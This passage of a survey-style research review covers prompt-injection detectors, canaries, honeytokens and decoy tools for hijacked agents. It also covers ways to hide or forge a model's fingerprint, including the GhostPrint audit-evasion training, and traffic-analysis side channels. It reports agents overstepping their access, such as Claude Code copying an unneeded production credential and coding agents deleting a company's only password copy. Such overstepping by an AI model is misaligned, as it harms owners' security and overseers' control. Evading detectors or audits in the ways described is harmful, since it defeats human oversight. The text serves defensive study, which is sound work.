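Later tests were much less favorable. *PromptSleuth* (2025) found that DataSentinel missed up to 48.8% of attacks on another benchmark, although it wrongly flagged only about 0.01% of clean texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that DataSentinel flagged only 38.3% of attempts to extract a system prompt. Many of those attempts simply ask for the prompt and contain nothing that looks like hijacking.

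Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a structural weakness that let informed attackers cut detection rates to as low as 1.5%, and they consider detectors trained like DataSentinel especially vulnerable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports attacks that got past DataSentinel in every case tested, but describes detectors as still useful against unsophisticated attacks. Liu and colleagues had left stronger adaptive attacks to future work, so their low error rates apply only to the attacks they tested. PromptSleuth checks whether the text's intent fits the application's task instead of using the secret code.

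Known-answer detection is therefore best used as a fast first filter. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a check took 1.6 seconds, while the application's model took 15.3 seconds to process a task. The method can also flag harmless instructions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. That could be a serious problem for an agent that reads email, since ordinary emails are full of requests.

### Canaries in prompts and documents

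Some attackers want the text an agent has been given, such as its system prompt or a confidential report. A canary in that text should appear in the agent's answer only if the agent has copied the text.

A model can reveal its system prompt but leave out the canary. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested the canary checks in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, on 11,000 requests that had all extracted a test application's system prompt. By default, both tools put a random word in front of the prompt and look for it in the answer. Vigil caught none of the requests, and Rebuff caught at most 1% of any type of request.

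Gakh and Bahsi then added a sentence to the system prompt in Rebuff's version of the test, telling the model that the canary word was a secret to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. The canary worked much better with this instruction. Rebuff now caught between 41% and 94% of requests, depending on the type. It did worst on the simplest requests, which just asked for the prompt, and missed most of them.

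*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a system that uses both warning signs to protect documents. It adds random markers to each passage that an application retrieves, then has the model produce two answers. The normal answer should contain no markers. The second answer, hidden from the user, responds to the same question plus an order to reveal the markers, so it should contain nearly all of them. If a user tells the model to hide or disguise the markers, the normal answer may look clean, but the second will probably lack them too.

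The second answer raised detection of ordinary attempts to extract documents only slightly, from 98.2% to 99.2%. It helped far more when attackers adapted to the defense, raising detection from 51.8% to 94.1% for one kind of attack and from 23.4% to 95.6% for another. On harmless questions, CanaryRAG raised false alarms at most 0.15% of the time. Its main drawback is that it needs about 1.9 times the usual computation.

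CanaryRAG also limits the damage by checking each piece of the answer before releasing it and stopping when it finds a marker. In one test on a medical knowledge base, it reduced the share of passages that attackers recovered from 97.4% to 1.6%, even though they could keep trying after each alert. The system aims to prevent wholesale copying, so someone could still learn individual facts by asking ordinary questions.

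### Fake credentials and decoy tools

Honeytokens can catch a hijacked agent that goes looking for passwords or keys. If an agent can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and an attacker has it take one at random, the chance of detection is

k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the monitor misses a fake credential when the agent leaks it. With one real key, four fakes and a 5% miss rate, the chance is 76%. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, who give this formula, warn that it fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real. A label such as "production database" next to the real key might be enough.

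The prototype keeps real credentials in a store that the agent's tools read directly, and puts only fake ones in the text given to the model. If that text contains no real credentials, m is zero and any credential the model leaks will be fake. The monitor can still miss a fake if the agent encodes it or reveals it one character at a time.

A decoy tool is a function on the agent's tool list that no real task requires. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) added three decoy tools, with names such as exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server, and planted five fake credentials. They also used an allowlist, an ordinary security control that raises an alert if the agent sends money, messages or data to a destination the organization hasn't approved.

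They tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work, with 512 attack runs for each of four models:

| Model | Runs that raised an alert | Decoy tool alerts | Allowlist alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The allowlist accounted for most of the detections on every model. Rassul and Rashid say the fake credentials never raised an alert in these runs because the agents didn't browse the files that contained them, although the credentials did catch some attacks in other runs that specifically targeted credentials.

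The models refused many of the attacks, which left nothing to detect, so the low overall rates are not necessarily a weakness. Rassul and Rashid report catching 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. But they also report that, without a defense, attacks succeeded in only 10% of 512 runs on GPT-4o-mini (about 51) and in none on GPT-5-mini. The larger counts are probably based on a looser definition of success, which makes the 90.7% and 100% figures hard to interpret.

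Rassul and Rashid also tried 48 attacks designed to avoid the traps. None of the 43 successful runs on GPT-4o-mini escaped detection, and GPT-5-mini refused every attack. On the other two models, 7 of 41 successful runs escaped detection, all through gaps in the allowlist's checks. Some of the attacks were unrealistic. For example, one told the agent to run a decoy tool by name, which an attacker who knew about the traps would be unlikely to do.

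An attack that uses only approved tools and destinations would escape all three defenses. For example, a hijacked agent could email a confidential file to a supplier on the approved list.

### When a loyal agent takes the bait

Honeytokens work well against people because employees have no reason to use a password they weren't given. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the same reasoning to decoy tools with names such as admin_shell, which it says have no legitimate use. But agents explore more freely than employees do, so an agent that hasn't been hijacked may still try a tool it has no legitimate reason to use.

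*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a clear counterexample. A loyal agent had the correct key for a database of records in its instructions, but it opened a page meant for software developers, used a fake key it found there, and lost its access. In another run, a loyal agent using a different model saw the fake key and ignored it. Both models were small, and two runs can't show how common the mistake is.

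Larger models can also go beyond their instructions. *SNARE* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had to write a file for moving a database. The agent opened a credentials file it didn't need and copied a production credential into its work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) presents 500 harmless scenarios for studying this behavior, such as a cleanup request in which an agent also deletes the only copy of a company's passwords. None of these cases involves an attacker, but a honeytoken in the same place could have raised an alert.

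A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until an agent uses a fake credential. Snare's *Credential-use tripwires for AI agents* describes a tool, unrelated to the SNARE study, that does this, ignoring agents that only read the file. It would probably not have raised an alert when Claude Code copied the credential, but would still have flagged Ghifiardi's loyal agent, which used the fake key. Waiting can also miss a hijacked agent that reads a file and sends its contents away without trying any of the credentials itself.

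The choice of bait involves a similar tradeoff. Rassul and Rashid gave their decoy tools blatantly malicious names so that uncompromised agents would avoid them, but a subtle attacker would avoid them too. More hijacked agents will try a fake key that looks useful, but so will more uncompromised ones.

Rassul and Rashid saw no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 10,000 tasks a day would get 79 false alarms daily. The runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, so they cover less variety than 485 different tasks would.

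According to Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client*, an organization's approved coding agents will eventually set off a canary, and those alerts are noise. Tracebit's product steers approved agents away from its canaries and labels each alert to show whether the agent was approved. This should reduce false alarms, but a hijacked agent may well be an approved one, so a security team that dismissed every alert from an approved agent could miss a hijacking.

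The blog post *Honeypots for AI Agents* finds some value in false alarms because they show what agents try to access even when they haven't been hijacked, and where the organization should restrict access. For example, if a coding agent keeps opening a file of passwords, the organization could move the file.

Decoys also clutter the text an agent has to process. Software usually sends the descriptions of an agent's tools with every request, so each decoy tool adds to the cost and gives the agent another option to choose by mistake. The effect on performance can be small. CanaryRAG's markers lowered a standard measure of answer quality by at most 0.003; in the medical test, it fell from 0.517 to 0.515. Rassul and Rashid's checks added less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call.

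### What an alert locates

Each method raises an alert at a different stage of an attack. Suppose a hijacked agent did the following:

| Time | Agent's action | Possible alert | What the alert locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opens an email containing a prompt injection | Known-answer detection | The text that could hijack the agent |
| 9:01 | Sends a customer list to an approved supplier | None | Nothing |
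| 9:02 | Copies a confidential report into a reply | Canary in the report | The leaked document |
| 9:03 | Tries a fake password or calls a decoy tool | Honeytoken or decoy tool | The misuse |

Known-answer detection could stop this attack at the start, but it identifies only the email, not the sentence that caused the problem. PromptLocate searches the text for the injected passage. The later alerts don't show which email started the attack, so investigators would need a record of everything the agent had read. A decoy works whether the cause is an injection, a faulty tool or excessive permissions, which Tracebit counts as an advantage, but the organization still has to find the cause before it can safely restart the agent.

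AgentShield checks each call before the tool runs, so it could block the 9:03 action but not undo the earlier ones, and by then the customer list is already gone. *Honeypots for AI Agents* makes the same point about canaries in general, and adds that they cover only the places where someone thought to plant them.

Ghifiardi measured how much a honeytoken, in this case a fake key, adds to fixing the underlying weakness. A small model tried to export protected records from a server in 60 sessions. When a page on the server exposed the real key, the model succeeded in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi removed the page, it failed in all 20. When he replaced the real key with a fake one, it also failed in all 20, but the server detected the agent and cut off its access in 19. Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft, so the fake key's added benefit was identifying the agent attempting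 it.

The fake key worked because it was where the agent looked for a real one. In an earlier trial, the decoys were elsewhere on the server and the real key was still exposed, and another model went straight to the real key and exported the records in six requests. Decoys would probably also fail against a hijacked agent whose own credentials already open everything the attacker wants, since it would not need to try a fake key.

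An automatic response can limit further damage, but it should be easy to reverse in case the agent is loyal. Ghifiardi's server blocked only the agent that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. In one test with several attacking agents, three lost access as soon as they tried to use the fake key, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, while the others could continue. Blocking a loyal agent for 15 minutes may be acceptable if it is writing a report, but not if it is handling urgent payments.

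## How well can models and decoys be disguised?

Most of the tests described so far involved services that made no effort to hide their model and intruders that did not look for traps. The odds of detection change when services and intruders take these precautions. An operator can alter the answers that would reveal its model, and a dishonest provider can also train a cheap model to pass as an expensive one. Intruders can examine a password before using it.

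### Hiding a model from its questioners

Pasquini and colleagues tested a defense built specifically against LLMmap. Blocking its eight exact questions would do little, because an attacker could paraphrase them or retrain the classifier on similar ones, such as how to kill a person instead of how to build a bomb. The defense therefore inspected the model's answers. It flagged any answer that contained even part of the model's or developer's name, or a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot provide". Identity questions and harmful requests were LLMmap's most effective questions, and their answers were also the easiest to detect reliably.

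The application then replaced each flagged answer. One version always returned the same short refusal. The other returned an answer to the question from a model picked at random from those in the study. Both cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The second worked better because its answers misled the classifier into identifying the wrong models, while the fixed refusal only removed evidence.

Either version could make a real service worse. A shopping assistant built on Google's Gemma would flag its own answer whenever it recommended a Google phone. Borrowing answers also sends every request the operator's model refuses to a random model, which might comply. Pasquini and colleagues add that blocking every revealing kind of question would make the model much less useful.

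The defense also works only if the operator knows which kinds of question to expect. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other kinds of question, LLMmap's accuracy returned to about its normal level. They also tried three sets of 30 prompts drawn at random from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 ordinary instructions such as summarizing a paragraph or finding synonyms. Each Alpaca prompt revealed less than an LLMmap question did, but accuracy reached 90% with enough of them.

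Pasquini and colleagues argue that an attacker could avoid detection by drawing probes from the same pool as honest users' requests. That is right in principle, but the pool depends on the service. A bank's assistant gets few requests for synonyms, so Alpaca's prompts would stand out. The attacker would need probes that match the service, in this case questions about banking. AdaptPrint works this way.

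### Can a model be hidden without changing what it does?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is inevitable because models behave differently. They contrast models with operating systems, whose makers could in theory standardize the details that Nmap reads, such as the order of certain packet fields, without changing what the system does for its users. A language model's function is to produce answers, so an operator who hides the differences in those answers also changes what the model does for its users.

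This argument is informal and depends on what "function" means. If it means the exact probability of every possible answer, the claim is true by definition, because changing those probabilities changes the function. But operators usually care about whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe. Many differently worded answers can be equally good, so an operator might change the wording a lot with little loss of quality.

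Kurian and colleagues tried to disguise a model by passing its answers through a second language model, which rewrote them while keeping their meaning. This reduced fingerprinting accuracy. It should work best against tests that rely on style and less well against tests of obscure facts, such as KBF, because the rewriting preserves the facts. Rewriting every answer is also expensive. If one request in 10,000 is a probe, the operator pays for 10,000 rewrites to disguise one answer.

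An operator could instead train the model to answer differently. The best evidence on how much less useful this would make the model comes from research on fraud.

### Passing off a cheap model as an expensive one

In June 2026, Zhang, Li and Wang studied a provider that sells access to a strong model but serves a weaker one trained to pass customers' audits. They assume the provider knows what kind of questions the customer will ask and how the customer will judge the answers, but not the exact questions. They defend this assumption by arguing that an audit is credible only if its method is public.

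In the GhostPrint attack, the provider first asks the strong model the kind of questions it expects and trains the weak model to give the same replies. If the provider can see the strong model's token probabilities, it trains the weak model to match those too. The provider then builds its own copy of the customer's classifier. The weak model generates several answers to each question, and the provider trains it further on the answer that the copy scores as most like the strong model's.

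To save money, the provider leaves the weak model's original weights alone and trains only a small correction to them. Take one layer, in which the strong model multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W and the weak model multiplies it by W′. The provider adds a correction AB, the product of two narrow grids, which can adjust the layer in at most r independent directions. Zhang, Li and Wang prove that, with the best possible correction, the average squared error on the customer's questions is at most

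‖W − W′‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

Here ‖W − W′‖ measures how far apart the two layers are. Each λ measures how much the questions vary in one direction, starting with the largest. If the values are 10, 5, 0.1 and 0.1, they add up to 15.2 without a correction. A correction with r = 2 removes the 10 and the 5, leaving 0.2, so the limit on the error falls by about 99%. A provider can therefore do well against an audit whose questions are very similar, as LLMmap's are.

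They also prove that a small correction cannot make the weak layer match the strong one on every possible input. Both proofs cover only a single layer of a model, but they suggest a more careful version of Pasquini and colleagues' claim, in which a disguise can defeat a known test with little effort and still fail against someone who can send any query.

Zhang, Li and Wang tested GhostPrint on three pairs of models, each from one family. The audits were LLMmap, MET (Gao and colleagues' two-sample test) and LLM-idio, a classifier by Sun and colleagues that works on ordinary chat replies. Each cell shows how often the audit accepted the weak model before training, the weak model after training, and the genuine strong model:

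| Model served → model claimed | LLMmap | LLM-idio | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B → Gemma-1.1-7B | 12% / 95% / 92% | 7% / 59% / 99% | 7% / 23% / 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B → Qwen2-7B | 4% / 76% / 81% | 7% / 71% / 99% | 33% / 40% / 97% |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3-medium | 6% / 80% / 91% | 29% / 64% / 77% | 43% / 60% / 97% |

GhostPrint clearly defeated LLMmap, which accepted the fake Gemma slightly more often than the real one. MET resisted the attack much better, although the paper describes the attack as consistently bypassing the audits. All the MET figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 trials per model. If so, the fake Qwen2 passed only two more times after training. MET accepted Phi-3-mini 43% of the time before any training, so much of its weakness in this experiment was unrelated to forgery.

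A provider may be able to disguise a model without training it. Zhang, Li and Wang also tried a small classifier that spots audit questions and forwards them to the strong model. LLMmap then accepted the fake Qwen2 and the fake Phi-3 70% of the time, nearly as often as with GhostPrint. This did not work against LLM-idio, whose questions look like ordinary conversation. LLMmap accepted answers rewritten by Kurian and colleagues' method in 0% to 40% of tests, so the method was a poor way to forge a fingerprint. Impersonating a particular model is harder than hiding a model's identity, because any wrong name is enough to hide it.

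### What forgery costs

GhostPrint barely affected the weak models' performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.4% to 78.0% and Gemma-1.1-2B's from 10.7% to 8.7%, while Qwen2-1.5B's rose slightly. This counts against Pasquini and colleagues' claim in its practical sense, because training greatly changed what LLMmap detected but left the models about as useful as before.

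However, the customer still gets the weak model's abilities. The genuine Gemma-1.1-7B scored 49.6% on the same problems, so 20 of them would usually expose the fake, which would solve about two while the genuine model solved about ten. The fake Phi-3-medium would be much harder to catch this way, because the genuine model scored only 85.5%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for random digits, a customer would need to give each model about 400 problems.

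Zhang, Li and Wang say the training takes little compute because it adjusts only the small corrections. The weak models had between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers lacked the computing power to try the attack on much larger ones. The provider also has to collect the strong model's answers. Also having that model's token probabilities helps only slightly.

Impersonating another developer's model was harder. LLMmap never accepted Gemma-1.1-2B as Qwen2-7B, and it accepted Qwen2-1.5B as Gemma-1.1-7B only 6% of the time. LLM-idio accepted both fakes more than 95% of the time, so a customer who relied on it alone would almost always have missed them. LLMmap's resistance to this kind of impersonation would matter most when a reseller substitutes a model from a different developer than the one advertised, as appears to have happened in several cases that customers have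 found.

Running several audits helps even against a provider that has prepared for all of them. Zhang, Li and Wang trained a separate correction for each audit and added a router to weight them. The combined fakes passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, LLM-idio 51% to 58% and MET 17% to 53%. If the audits' errors were independent, a fake would pass all three 8% to 21% of the time, depending on the model family. But the genuine models would also fail at least one audit 9% to 32% of the time, so a customer should treat one failure as a reason to test again.

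The theory suggests two countermeasures, asking a wider range of questions and using a classifier that is harder to fool. The experiments give more support to the first. When the provider skipped the stage that targets the classifier, its success rate against LLM-idio fell by only four to seven percentage points, so keeping the classifier secret would not help much. Questions about obscure facts look promising because learning one boiling point doesn't help a model guess another, but GhostPrint did not test an audit that uses them.

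### When an intruder checks the bait

A careless decoy is very easy to detect. *PHANTOM* (2026) gives the example of a fake Amazon key made from a template, with a generic user name. Its format is correct, but a real key at a payments company would have a user name that matched the company's systems, such as payflow_payments_api_deploy. Intruders can also tune the programs that search code for passwords to flag keys with unusual patterns.

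Better decoys cost more to check, and Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, uses game theory to work out how an intruder's ability to check should affect the defender's choices. A simple example shows the main result. Suppose a real key is worth G to an intruder, using a decoy costs the intruder L, and a share p of the keys are decoys. Using an unchecked key then brings an average gain of

(1 − p)G − pL

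The intruder breaks even when the share of decoys, p, equals G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 30, that share is 25%. A defender who badly wants to catch intruders would choose roughly this share, because with more decoys the intruder would leave all the keys alone and set off no alerts.

Now suppose the intruder can run a perfect test that the defender doesn't notice. The intruder will use only the real keys and gain (1 − p)G on average, before paying for the test. Without the test, the best the intruder can do is use every key or none, whichever is better. The difference is what the test is worth:

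(1 − p)G − max[0, (1 − p)G − pL] = min[pL, (1 − p)G]

With 10% decoys the test is worth 3, because there are few decoys to avoid. With 50% it is worth 5, because there are fewer real keys to find. It is worth most at 25%, where both terms equal 7.5. The defender's preferred share of decoys therefore also gives the intruder the strongest reason to check. Gans proves that this holds for any informative private test, including an imperfect one.

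If the test costs more than 7.5, the intruder won't buy it and nothing changes. If it costs 3, an intruder facing 25% decoys will test every key and never set off an alert. To make testing unprofitable while keeping the keys attractive, the defender has to cut the share of decoys to 10%. This raises the intruder's average gain per key from 0 to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so the intruder benefits from the test being available even without running it.

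### Fewer alerts, more stolen keys

Gans also warns that cheaper testing can reduce the number of alerts without reducing attacks on real resources. Suppose a company splits 750 real keys and 250 decoys between two folders, Payments and Archive. An intruder knows roughly how many decoys each folder contains, and an alert doesn't stop the intruder immediately.

| | Real keys in Payments | Decoys in Payments | Real keys in Archive | Decoys in Archive |
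|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test costs 3 | 675 | 75 | 75 | 175 |
| Test costs 2 | 700 | 50 | 50 | 200 |

When the test costs 3, the intruder has nothing to gain from testing in either folder. Only the keys in Payments are worth using unchecked, so the company gets 75 alerts and loses 675 real keys. If the cost of the test falls to 2, the company has to swap 25 decoys in Payments for real keys from Archive to keep the intruder from testing. Alerts then fall to 50, while the number of real keys lost rises to 700. A security team that watched only the alerts might conclude that attacks were declining.

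In an earlier model of honeypots, *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) found that a deceptive defender sometimes does better when attackers can detect deception. Their attackers detect it with some fixed probability, whereas Gans's intruder decides whether to pay for a test, so both results can be right.

In practice, defenders don't know G. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) points out that an asset may be worth much more to a thief than to its owner, or much less. In the example above, if the intruder valued a real key at 20 instead of 10, the break-even share would be 40%. At a value of 5 it would be 14%, and a defender who had chosen 25% would scare the intruder away from every key.

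AI agents may also be worse at this calculation than Gans's intruder. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 110 runs in which the attack agent ARTEX faced planted values such as passwords and secret keys. ARTEX reported a planted value as a genuine finding in 30 runs, and recorded one but questioned it in only seven. Its doubts came from consistency checks, such as sending harmless requests to see whether a page gave the same reply to anything that looked like an attack. But in one run, it decided that an administrator's password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as real.

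These runs don't show how many alerts the decoys would have raised, because a model can report a key without using it. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to measuring this, in which the security company Horizon3.ai tested whether AI models fall for the same bait as human hackers. The models took obvious fake passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time, and did not reliably stop when they noticed something suspicious. For now, many agents may take bait that a more calculating intruder would refuse. This may not last, since an attacker can tell the agent to leave anything suspicious alone.

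### Who has the advantage?

| | Hiding a model | Forging a fingerprint | Planting decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves last | The questioner, who can switch to new questions | The customer, if the questions are new; the provider, if they are not | The intruder, who decides whether to check |
| Who pays each time | The questioner for each probe, the operator for disguising every answer | The customer for each audit question | The intruder for each check |
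| What the disguiser must keep secret | Which model is running | Which model is running | Which keys are decoys |
| What the tester must keep secret | Which messages are probes | The exact questions | That a check is taking place |

Operators who want to hide a model are in the weakest position. Asking 30 ordinary questions instead of LLMmap's eight costs the questioner nearly four times as much, but the original cost is tiny. Identifying a service with AdaptPrint costs about four cents, while an operator who uses a rewriter pays for extra computation on every answer to every customer.

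Decoys can shift costs onto the attacker. *Make the Adversary Spend More* measures this with a "deception exchange rate", which is the weighted sum of the resources each attacker wastes, divided by the resources the defender uses, counting staff time and risk. If a decoy costs $60 to run and wastes $30 of computing for each of four equally weighted attackers, the rate is 2. That may still be a poor result for the defender if the attackers are after something worth millions, because they can easily afford to lose $30 each.

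A provider that disguises a cheap model pays mainly up front, for training. If training costs F and the cheap model saves s on each request, the provider recovers that cost after F/s requests and profits from every later one. That calculation doesn't change if customers keep using the same published questions. A new kind of question may force the provider to train again, whereas a ready-made KBF check costs the customer less than a dollar.

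## What does fingerprinting reveal about users and operators?

The speed at which a model's answers arrive can help identify it, even if the operator rewrites them to hide their style. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words from anyone watching the connection, but not the size and timing of the packets. An internet provider, an employer or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to use these to work out which model someone is using, or what they are discussing, without querying the model.

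### A model's rhythm

A model takes time to calculate each token, and larger models generally take longer. Suppose that two tokens leave the server at times tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁. Each takes a steady time l to cross the network, plus a small random delay ε. The gap between their arrivals is

(tᵢ₊₁ + l + εᵢ₊₁) − (tᵢ + l + εᵢ) = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) + (εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ)

The steady delay cancels out, so distance alone doesn't hide the model's pace. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, measured these gaps for 16 small models running on one graphics processor. The table gives the average gap for three of them in milliseconds, with the standard deviation in brackets:

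| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet, Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 (0.6) | 7.3 (6.0) | 124 (184) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

Over the internet, the gaps between packets varied so much that the models' timing patterns overlapped heavily. The average gaps also rose about eighteenfold, probably because each packet carried many tokens. A steady network delay would not explain the increase, because it would delay every packet equally and leave the gaps unchanged.

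Alhazbi and colleagues calculated 36 measures of packet timing and size for each half-second of traffic, such as its regularity and its fastest burst, and trained a neural network to identify the model from them. They tested it on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using about 50 minutes of training traffic per model. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each model's traffic that the network recognizes. The score was 85% on traffic from a different day than the training traffic, 74% on traffic from a different country, and 71% on traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends encrypted traffic through an intermediate server.

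The classifier only had to distinguish ten models, and its results may partly reflect differences between the companies' servers. Many of its errors were between models from the same company, which could be due to similar models or shared equipment. Hardware matters, since the small models ran roughly ten times slower on an ordinary processor. A provider that bought faster chips could change its fingerprint without changing its model.

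An eavesdropper can often tell which company a user is connecting to from the network address, so the only new information they get from response timing is which model the user is talking to. Timing could be more useful to a customer who suspects that a reseller is secretly forwarding requests to another company's model. Alhazbi and colleagues had this case in mind, and they assume that the reseller won't add random delays because slower answers would annoy customers.

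In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified ten open models on their own server with 97.7% accuracy. The most useful of their 168 measures described bursts, unbroken runs of packets traveling in the same direction. In a test with less data, the burst measures alone reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all the measures together. They could even distinguish two models built on Qwen3-14B, one of which had extra scientific training. Adding instructions around each question, as LLMmap does, cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

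Part of this success may have come from the server software. The smallest burst of data in a reply barely varied in size for any one model, but it came in eight different sizes across the ten models. The researchers suggest that the server may have sent extra model-specific information. Many model servers repeat the model's name in every message, so a longer name makes a larger packet. If that happened here, the classifier was partly measuring the length of the name, and the models would be harder to identify on a server that left the name out.

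### Guessing the topic

Packet sizes can also reveal what a conversation is about. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to each message, so a longer word still makes a larger packet. In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use this to find people discussing a sensitive subject. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 wordings, and also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. For each model, they trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of conversation from packet sizes and timing.

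They then estimated how well the classifier would work with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, it would find 20% of the money laundering conversations without flagging any unrelated ones.

The estimate of 100% correct matches is fragile. It means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, which, judging by the study's other figures, contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm would have reduced the share of correct matches to

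0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000/2,300) ≈ 4%

McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about extrapolating from their test. They also note that an eavesdropper could become more confident by watching the same person over several conversations. The study covered only one sensitive topic, and others could be easier or harder to detect.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. By November, some other providers had declined to act and others had not replied.

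McDonald and Bar Or tested three kinds of fix on GPT-4o-mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% for a perfect classifier and would be about 50% for guessing here:

| Fix | How it works | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
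| Fake packets | Mixes invented packets with the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets keep the answer streaming smoothly but typically double or triple the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or thought would probably make the attack impractical with existing techniques.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *NetEcho*, finding a full defense in only one of the seven common chatbot deployments they examined. Their attacker first uses the same medical or legal application as the victim and records many conversations along with their network traffic. Software then finds the recordings whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model writes a conversation that fits those recordings and the victim's packets.

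On average, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, so even a successful one could contain serious errors. For example, someone might learn that a colleague had asked about an illness but get the symptoms wrong.

### Recognizing agents and their users

Agents can leave more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they also search, run code and create files. An agent that makes an image, for example, may write a short description, pause, and then deliver a large file. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used such patterns to distinguish 50 agents with an F1 score of 0.866.

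They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used, since a doctor and a programmer would probably choose different ones. Their system, AgentPrint, ranked 12 groups of occupations. The right group was among its first three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations well suited to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. Three random guesses would include it 25% of the time.

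The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people. That test used their preferences among agents, so it is weaker evidence of what an eavesdropper could learn from everyday traffic.

Traffic can also reveal what a team of agents is working on. Pouryousef and colleagues distinguished ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and fixing software, with about 86% accuracy. When they could see only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 67% to 78%, depending on how the agents were organized. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own equipment, so accuracy could be lower on busy commercial services.

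An employer might use network traffic to find agents that staff are running without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) warns that this requires a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that the result is only a probability. The result also doesn't show which employee or program was responsible. The employer could also learn the topics of conversations it had no reason to monitor.

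A website can observe more than an eavesdropper because it can record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students on a site built for the study, where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, jumped straight to buttons, or repeatedly deleted and retyped their entries.

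A classifier trained on these habits and on browser settings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The method identifies the agent, but not necessarily the model behind it. People who use password managers or assistive software may also paste text or avoid the mouse, and a study of 56 students can't show how often a website would mistake such people for agents.

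Recognizing an agent can help single out its user. Suppose a site has a million visitors and one in 10,000 uses a particular agent. Recognizing the agent narrows the possibilities to 100 people. If the site also knows that the visitor lives in a city with 1% of the site's visitors, and living there is unrelated to using the agent, only about one person remains.

A site may have a legitimate reason to detect agents, such as charging for automated access or stopping fraud. A malicious site could show agents a page that people never see. *A Whole New World* (2025) warns that such a site could also identify an agent's model and tailor an attack to it. A user who then visited the same address might see a normal page and have no idea why the agent had misbehaved.

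### What operators give away

The most obvious thing fingerprinting can reveal about an operator is whose model it uses. Bruckner found that a flagship model sold under a company's own brand gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. The match doesn't show that the company broke a license, but it would interest customers who thought they were paying for original technology.

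A competitor who knows which model an operator uses can estimate the operator's costs from the developer's published prices. For example, if the model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, an answer that uses 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs about 0.4 cents. The estimate is rough because the competitor can't see discounts or the exact length of the hidden system prompt.

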